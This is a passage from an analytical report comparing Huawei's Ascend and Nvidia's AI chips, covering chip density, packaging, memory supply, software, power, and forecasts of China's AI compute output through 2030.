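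Nvidia also uses larger dies. Blackwell has two dies of roughly the maximum size, with about twice the 950's total area. If Rubin's dies are as large, its greater density and area together give it about four times as many transistors as the 950. That accounts for a factor of about four in the 17.5-fold gap and leaves another factor of about four. Epoch AI attributes the rest to the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and the power each chip can draw. This part of the gap doesn't come directly from SMIC's older process, so Huawei could in principle narrow it with better engineering.

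Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same process as the 950, so the first doubling can't come from higher density. If the design stays equally efficient, the 960 will need about 1,600 square millimetres of logic instead of 800, and the 970 will need about 2,700, even with a 20% density gain from N+4. Huawei would have to use larger dies, which have lower yields, or put more dies in each package, where one bad connection can ruin all the good dies and expensive memory. Epoch AI therefore describes Huawei's plan as mainly a packaging roadmap. Chinese companies are good at packaging, but nobody outside Huawei knows what yields to expect.

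Nvidia's packages are growing too. Chip companies measure packages in reticles, a reticle being the maximum size of a single die. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Part of that area holds memory, but the largest package would still have room for far more logic than the 970 needs.

Stacking dies increases transistor density further. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly stack two layers of logic, and if TSMC makes both on A16, each square millimetre of the chip's footprint will hold more than 500 million transistors. A single layer made on SMIC's N+4 will hold about 137 million, so Nvidia's density advantage would grow from two times to almost four times. Huawei also plans to stack logic, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030. This comparison could overstate Nvidia's advantage, because designers often use an older process for the lower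 layer, as AMD does in its MI450X.

Improvements in one part of a chip can also make room for improvements in another. Rubin moves the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies, which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. Nvidia is also designing its own base layer for HBM stacks, which will handle some of the memory control. Nvidia says this will free up 25% more of the compute die and increase memory bandwidth by 30%. To copy this, Huawei would need a memory supplier that can build such stacks, and Chinese suppliers are about two generations behind.

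### Bandwidth, price and delivered performance

Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. The B300 reads its memory only twice as fast as the 950DT. Rubin widens the ratio to 5.5, but the 960DT should bring it back to about 2.3. The bandwidth gap is smaller because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a four-year lag leaves Huawei much less far behind in bandwidth.

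This pattern may not last. Rubin has nearly three times the bandwidth of the B300, which came out only a year earlier. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman thought that China might reach parity in bandwidth as soon as the next generation if recent trends continued, though they warned that controls on HBM could prevent it. Huawei's targets also depend on memory that China can't yet make. To reach the 970's bandwidth, its suppliers would need stacks between Blackwell's HBM3E and Rubin's HBM4. Huawei has already had to compromise once, with the 950PR, the version it shipped first, which probably uses cheaper memory than HBM and has half the bandwidth of the 910C.

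The gap in performance per dollar is also smaller than the gap in speed. A B300 costs about $40,000. Huawei hasn't published a price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes $20,000. At that price, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A different price would change both results. In earlier generations, Huawei priced its chips roughly in line with their speed. In 2022, the Ascend 910B had just over a third of the H100's 16-bit speed and cost just over a third as much.

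A chip's performance depends on the task. Tech Buzz China modelled the B300, as sold in Nvidia's GB300 systems, against the 950DT. It estimated that the B300 has about twice the memory capacity and bandwidth, and is about three times as fast at inference and eight to ten times as fast at training large models. Energy use per generated token was about the same. The estimates are based on specifications and a few published measurements, since hardly anyone outside China has tested the 950DT.

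According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Tech Buzz China considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training. On its figures, 50,000 Huawei 950DTs would take about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, while 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

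### Larger systems of weaker chips

In a training cluster, fast links connect the chips within each group, and a slower network connects the groups. Nvidia's standard group is a rack of 72 chips, the NVL72. Huawei builds much larger groups to make up for its weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only networking equipment.

| | CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) |
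|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed at 16 bits | 0.30 exaflops | 0.18 exaflops |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

These figures show Huawei's system ahead of Nvidia's on everything except power. Liao takes them largely from the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, and argues that analysts who compare single chips miss Huawei's strategy of making thousands of chips behave as much as possible like one machine. Huawei can draw on long experience with optical networks, and being able to reliably buy a system matters more to its customers than having the best one in the world.

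This argument has merit, but the table overstates Huawei's strength by comparing 16 Huawei racks with one Nvidia rack and by using 16-bit arithmetic. A rack of 72 B300s reaches 0.97 exaflops at 4 bits, a format the 910C doesn't have. CloudMatrix also needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. It fills 160 cabinets, covers about 1,000 square metres, and delivers 16 exaflops at 4-bit precision. Six or seven racks of Rubin chips would match that speed. The SuperPoD's strength is its 1,152 terabytes of memory, which can hold very large models and many users' conversations at once.

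In an NVL72 rack of B300s, each of the 72 chips can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, even when they all send at once. Traffic leaving the rack drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so Nvidia's software keeps the heaviest communication inside the rack where possible. CloudMatrix also lets every chip send data to any other at full speed, which is about 400 gigabytes a second.

Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD connects them in a hierarchy: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have a short, fast connection, but data crossing the SuperPoD has to pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second for each chip in each direction, but this is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Huawei hasn't published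 the more useful figure, bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data per second that can cross from one half of the system to the other.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which suit this design well. In these models, each token passes through only a few of hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and calculate. The messages between chips are tiny, so the amount of data the links can carry per second matters less than the delay before each message arrives. For other work, engineers have to arrange the calculation so that most traffic stays between neighbouring chips.

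Huawei says that in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary servers, communication takes up more than 40% of the training time. According to 李, Huawei says its new network raises utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation, from 20% to 35% in a cluster of that size. That would be like having 75% more chips. But a better network can only bring chips closer to their peak speed, so it can't make up for a fivefold or ninefold difference in that peak, especially as Nvidia's customers improve their utilisation too.

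Huawei seems to be moving away from very large systems. In 2025 it planned a SuperPoD of 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the 960 system it presented in September 2026 has 4,096, according to 财经网, and delivers the same 8 exaflops at 8 bits as the 8,192-chip Atlas 950. It also replaces 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 larger units beside the chips, which Huawei says saves 550 kilowatts and doubles the time between failures. Both changes should make the system easier to run. Huawei reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, so buyers are willing to accept some complexity.

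### What weaker software costs Huawei

CUDA is the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. CUDA came out in 2007, more than a decade before CANN. AI companies have spent years finding CUDA's faults, and Nvidia has used what it learned from them to improve both the software and its next chips. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN crashes often and is poorly documented.

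Software can matter more than a whole generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. If CANN leaves Ascend chips idle for even a small part of the time these results imply is possible, the real performance gap is much larger than the chips' specifications indicate.

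The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Such problems appear to slow training on Huawei's chips in general. The B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT at 8 bits, but Tech Buzz China estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast in actual training. Idle time, failures and restarts on Huawei's chips would account for the difference.

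CANN is improving, though. Meituan says it finished the large training run mentioned earlier without going back to a saved copy of the model. Tech Buzz China infers, from the memory size Meituan described, that the run used chips like the 910B, which are older and weaker than the ones DeepSeek now has. Meituan hasn't disclosed how efficient the run was, so the result shows only that such a run is possible. Huawei has also open-sourced much of CANN, and says 61% of CANN's developers now come from outside the company.

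Export controls may speed this up, and they probably protect Nvidia's software lead less than any other part of its lead. Chinese AI companies that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, and their fixes help every later user. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up in software, but finds that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

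### Deliveries, delays and electricity

Nvidia's roadmap matters only if the chips arrive and customers can switch them on. In June 2026, some people doubted Rubin's timing, but suppliers quoted in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) expected deliveries to pick up from the third quarter. They were right, as Rubin brought in $20 billion of revenue in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

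Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, its fastest start for any product. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) converts this to 72,000 chips. Each chip counts as nearly 9 H100e, so Rubin alone adds about 640,000 H100e a month. That is more than two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

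Rubin Ultra has bigger problems. Nvidia planned to sell it in a denser rack called Kyber, which has reportedly slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia's chief executive insisted in July that the roadmap was intact, but he didn't address the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia may cut the chip's memory from the original 1 terabyte to as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Rubin Ultra will be less than 10% faster than Rubin.

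If that is right, Nvidia's individual chips will not get much faster between late 2026 and the release of Feynman. A delay to Feynman would then matter a lot, since Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips twice in the same period. McGuire assumes that a new Nvidia chip makes up only 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second, so even if Feynman is released on schedule in 2028, it would not dominate sales until 2029.

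Customers also need time to install the chips. Some Rubin racks were already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two smaller cloud companies by mid-November, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Others will take longer. Nvidia says such a data centre usually takes about six months to build, but that ready-made containers holding seven racks could cut this to 14 days on a prepared site. Huawei's customers have a similar wait, and Cottier and Bye assumed a four-month lag for the chips at Horinger. Because both sides face delays of a few months, installation time makes little difference to a lead of about four years.

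A shortage of electricity could keep chips idle for longer. A GB200 rack draws about 145 kilowatts, so adding 1,000 racks a month would require 145 megawatts of new power each time, even if Rubin used no more power than Blackwell. That is nearly as much as all of Horinger uses now. At the same rate per chip, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would need about 2 gigawatts if they draw as much as those in a CloudMatrix.

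Electricity is therefore a much tighter limit for Nvidia's customers than for Huawei's. China's plentiful electricity, which McGuire counts among the country's strengths, lets Chinese companies tolerate inefficient systems like CloudMatrix. But it would help China catch up only if Huawei had many more chips.

More efficient chips also ease the power shortage. Nvidia claims that Rubin generates ten times as many tokens as Blackwell from the same amount of power, and Epoch AI quotes another Nvidia claim of 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. Nvidia sells the chips, but even a much smaller gain than it claims would let a data centre with a fixed power supply do more work by replacing its old chips. Nvidia would also keep a large lead in a serious power shortage. If half the computing power it ships in 2026 stood idle for a year, Huawei's entire output would still equal less than 8% of the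 half in use.

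## How many AI chips can China make by 2030?

Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them will contain Chinese HBM. Its stock of foreign HBM is running out, so its output for the rest of the decade depends mostly on how quickly Chinese companies learn to make HBM. Epoch AI's estimates imply that they could supply enough for roughly 1 million Ascends in 2028 and, if everything goes well, for 3 to 4.5 million faster ones in 2030. Those 2030 chips would total 12 to 18 million H100e, less than the 23 million H100e Nvidia is making in 2026.

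### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average speed per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 times |
| Total | 0.88 million H100e | 23 million H100e | about 26 times |

Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are slower. Together, these gaps leave the total computing power of its output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Closing only one gap would not be enough to catch up. Huawei would reach 15% of Nvidia's total if it made as many chips at their present speed, and 25% if it matched Nvidia's chip speed but not its volume.

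Epoch AI estimated the 1.5 million by adding up how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. The last column below shows those numbers multiplied by each chip's speed.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
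| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, but they provide 43% of the compute because the older 910C is faster than the 950. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. The match is only limited support for the total, because half of it comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 950PRs.

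### Why memory is the bottleneck

Each Huawei Ascend 910C chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and until recently nearly all of them came from South Korea. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that China had bought 13 million stacks by the time the US controls took effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement.

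Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. About a fifth of chips fail in packaging, which also wastes their memory, so each working 910C uses ten stacks rather than eight. The 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made through 2025 consumed 6.1 million stacks, and 300,000 of the smaller 910Bs consumed another 1.5 million. That left about 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make the other 150,000. After that, Huawei can get memory only from Chinese factories and smugglers.

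Logic dies are much less scarce. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and denser chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If 35% of the dies work and each chip uses two, one wafer provides logic for about 25 chips. At that rate, making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's projected 2026 capacity.

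SMIC may not have capacity to spare. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, warned that a shortage at SMIC could hold back Huawei's rival Cambricon, and SMIC also has to make processors for Huawei's phones. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC. If SMIC turns out to be the tighter limit, Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei are too high.

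The Chinese government's requests suggest that it considers memory the bigger problem. Patel and colleagues reported that in trade talks in 2025 it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%.

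### How quickly CXMT can expand

CXMT has a good base for making HBM, because the stacked dies are a kind of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory it already produces in large quantities. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers it will devote to HBM:

| End of year | All CXMT wafers per month | Wafers for HBM per month |
|---|---|---|
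| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

CXMT wastes most of the wafer area it uses for HBM. Wang and colleagues think that about 35% of its HBM dies work and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Those figures are for stacks of eight dies. The best chips use stacks of twelve, which are harder to make because more dies can crack, warp or bond badly.

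CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and their forecast for 2028 already includes the effect they expect this to have.

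CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses its memory. Most of the HBM in Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips therefore comes from a period when CXMT was using far fewer wafers. Accounting for the ramp-up and the delay cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

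The estimate may still be too high. No Chinese maker had HBM in volume production as of 25 November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei says the 950DT uses memory of its own design but hasn't disclosed who makes it.

There are also hopeful signs for China. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT began mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM in September. Wang and colleagues had expected that generation to be difficult to make without extreme ultraviolet machines. They also think CXMT may skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* notes that both companies will present memory research at a leading chip conference in February 2027,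 though a good research chip is weak evidence of high factory yields.

### Smuggled memory and slower memory

Huawei appears to be counting on smuggled HBM for its next chip. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers the Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Smugglers bring it in attached to processors weak enough to fall below the US limits. The investigation relies on anonymous sources and doesn't estimate how much memory is smuggled. SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they comply with export rules.

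Rising chip prices are evidence that memory is scarce. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months. That is nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. Cambricon and smaller companies raised their prices too. Reuters' sources said that Chinese buyers typically pay several times as much for HBM as buyers elsewhere.

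Nobody knows how much HBM is smuggled into China. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory whose revenue had jumped, assumed the extra revenue came from smuggled HBM, and estimated the volume at a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result speculative. HBM has since become far more expensive in China, so the same amount of money now buys much less.

Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia even with large amounts of smuggled memory. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. This would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and several times that at recent black-market prices. Huawei's output would rise from about 1 million H100e to 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

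A cheaper option is to use less HBM. The slower memory in the 950PR is probably close to LPDDR, the type used in phones, and CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called such memory unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei passed that number largely by building a chip for the stage of inference where slow memory matters least.

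Epoch AI's forecasts for Chinese HBM leave out the 950PR, so they understate how much compute Huawei can make. Including it would roughly quadruple the compute Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2026, from about 120,000 H100e to 500,000. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it plans to use slow memory in later chips. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that a 960PR will follow in the third quarter of 2027, so Huawei may use slow memory again.

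### Output from Chinese HBM, 2026 to 2030

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would outproduce it by nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Epoch AI splits this gap in two:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
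| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In this forecast, Huawei's memory shortage eases greatly as CXMT expands and wastes less. But Nvidia also gets much more compute out of each gigabyte, which cancels more than half of the improvement. Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, only slightly more than the 0.88 million it is making in 2026 using foreign and slower memory. Nvidia's output would rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Huawei would do better in memory bandwidth but still reach only about 3% of Nvidia's total.

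The 2028 figure for Nvidia depends heavily on how much HBM the Rubin Ultra, a chip that doesn't exist yet, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, a quarter of the 1 terabyte in early reports. If Nvidia used the full terabyte, its share of the world's HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many of these chips. Huawei's share would then be closer to 4% than 1%. A terabyte now seems unlikely, but this design choice matters more than most of the assumptions about China.

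Huawei's decision to bring the 960DT forward to early 2027 matters much less. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to sell in 2026. As long as HBM is the bottleneck, Huawei could make only a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs, so switching to the new chip would reduce its total compute by a third.

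Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is rough. It assumes that by the end of that year, all Chinese companies together will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. This assumption is generous, since one published estimate of China's total is 1.4 million. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, using a chip called the Ascend 980. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980, but Epoch AI assumes it will be twice as fast as the 970, or about 4 H100e. At that speed, Huawei's 2030 production would be 3 to 4.5 million chips.

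Huawei's output in 2030 would then be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output only once between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would make 6% to 9% as much as Nvidia in 2030. If Nvidia kept doubling every year, as it does in Epoch AI's forecast up to 2028, the figure would be 3% to 4.5%. So Huawei's output could well rise from about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, but it would still be far below Nvidia's in 2030.

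### Why other forecasts differ

The best-known forecast is McGuire's from December 2025. In its high case, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire chose this case to be generous to Huawei, but people often quote it as his prediction. His median case starts below 3% and falls to 1% in 2027.

| Chips made | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI |
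|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Nvidia, 2027 | 10.1 million | 10.1 million | |

For 2025, McGuire's high case was right about the number of chips. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Huawei alone seems to have made. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of Chinese production, including confident ones from governments. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to make fewer chips than McGuire assumed, so its estimate of Huawei's share, just under 4%, is close to his high case.

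The two methods diverge after 2026. McGuire assumes that Huawei doubles the number of chips, without accounting for where the memory will come from, while Epoch AI starts from the memory supply. McGuire's high case of four million chips in 2027 would need far more HBM than CXMT can supply, so Huawei could reach it only through large-scale smuggling or by making millions of chips with slow memory.

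SemiAnalysis is more optimistic than McGuire about SMIC's capacity but sees memory as a tighter limit on production. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the early Ascend dies, while SemiAnalysis expected it to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, the American lead in production depends heavily on the export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei's output could jump within months if it found a large new supply of HBM. More memory would help less if McGuire is right, because SMIC couldn't make enough dies to go with it.

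Some analysts expect China to do much better. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) predicts that SMIC will have good yields at 5 nanometres by the end of 2027 and that CXMT will make HBM4-class memory by 2028, after which US controls would no longer constrain China. Part of its evidence is that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew about twentyfold in under three years. But much of the recent growth came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues found that in the first quarter of 2026 CXMT's prices rose by about 57% and its shipments by only 11%. Futurum also expects CXMT to ship HBM3E in 2026, though CXMT was still struggling with HBM3 that year. The forecast is easier to defend as a claim that Chinese chips will be good enough for many uses than as a claim about how much compute China will have.

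### Other Chinese chip designers

In May 2026, Morgan Stanley projected that Huawei would have 62% of the Chinese market that year, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. If compute followed these shares, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.4 million H100e in 2026, or 6% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is probably too high, because market shares usually measure revenue and the smaller companies' chips tend to be slow.

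Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its main product, the Siyuan 590, has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's 2020 A100, so 500,000 of them would add the equivalent of about 125,000 H100s. Its faster successor, the 690, had not officially launched as of September. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000 chips, according to one of Reuters' sources.

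These companies compete with Huawei for the same memory and SMIC wafers, so their growth comes partly at Huawei's expense. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Counting every company that uses Chinese HBM would raise the 2028 total from about 1 million H100e to perhaps 1.5 million. The US also has other chip designers, which are much bigger than these Chinese companies. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia gets only 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, and CXMT's share of HBM wafers will be about 12%, so companies such as Google and AMD could have about as much memory as Nvidia.

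### What could prove the forecasts wrong

China is most likely to beat these forecasts before 2030 by improving its memory production. Epoch AI already assumes that yields improve, but CXMT could also devote more of its factories to HBM. If CXMT used half of its wafers for HBM in 2028 instead of a fifth, Huawei could make about 2.5 million H100e, other things being equal. To do this, CXMT would have to buy a lot of extra equipment and give up some very profitable sales. Even then, Huawei's output would be only 2.5% of Nvidia's.

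Huawei's long-term hope is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of logic and bonds one on top of the other. This fits more transistors in the same area and shortens some of the wires between them, so signals arrive sooner and use less power. LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of the two layers directly, because ordinary solder bumps are too large and too far apart. Huawei says its first folded phone processor, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and can either run 13% faster or use 41% less power when slowed down.

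The first folded Ascend, the 990, is not due until 2030, because large AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. They produce far more heat, and large dies are more likely to have defects, which matters more when both dies in a stack must work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-processor example, both dies would be good in 49% of randomly matched pairs of phone-sized dies, but in only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it would still need twice as many good dies per chip.

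China can buy most of the tools for hybrid bonding, which US controls largely don't cover. At Besi, the leading maker of one kind of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. LogicFolding could therefore matter a lot in the 2030s, when Huawei's main constraint may be the amount of logic per chip rather than memory. It can't add much to the total for 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack denser logic two years earlier.

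Chinese lithography machines are further away. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) draw on the history of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's only commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. They conclude that forecasts should start from the late 2030s for Chinese EUV at commercial scale, and suggest the mid-2030s for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), the older type that SMIC uses now. They acknowledge reasons to expect faster progress, such as heavy state support and the chance to copy what ASML did, but think that anyone predicting either machine in the 2020s needs strong evidence.

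Recent news fits that view. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which chip factories are now testing. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, estimates that China makes five such machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and says that China's EUV prototype has not yet made any chips. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that another company has shown a 15-watt EUV light source, and puts even this one component three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without Chinese machines as long as its imported ones keep working, but the proposed MATCH Act could make the Chinese machines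 matter sooner.

A disruption in Taiwan would change the forecasts more than any likely advance by China's engineers. Nvidia depends on TSMC, which makes most of its advanced chips there, and no other foundry could replace it. A war or blockade could cut Nvidia's output to a small fraction of its present level for years, while Huawei might keep making chips through SMIC. The chips already installed would reduce the impact. On the figures below, about 41 million H100e will be outside China at the end of 2026, and if Chinese production followed Epoch AI's optimistic path, it would take until about 2031 to match that number. The crisis would probably also slow Chinese factories by cutting them off from foreign parts and materials.

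### Illustration: China's share of the world's compute after 2026

A country's share of all installed chips changes more slowly than its share of new ones. The table starts with Zakaria's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, out of 20 million worldwide, and adds Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 production. It assumes that every Huawei Ascend chip stays in China, no new Nvidia chips go there and nobody retires old chips.

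| | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside China | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Worldwide | 20 million | 24 million | 44 million |
| China's share | 9% | 4% | 6% |

The illustration omits newly smuggled chips and the output of Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which would raise China's share. It also omits new chips from Google, AMD and other American designers, which would lower it. Without counting those American chips, China would have needed another 1.3 million H100e from smuggling and its smaller designers in 2026 to keep its 9% share. That is about twice what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in altogether up to 2025.

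## Does a lead in computing power keep US models ahead?

US companies still have the best AI models, but their lead in models is much smaller than their lead in compute. They have perhaps 10 to 25 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, depending on what one counts. The best Chinese models trail by only about three months on general tests and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Compute strongly affects how good a model is, but only a very large difference in compute causes a long delay, and followers can save compute in ways that leaders can't.

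### What developers use compute for

Training a language model takes roughly this many operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

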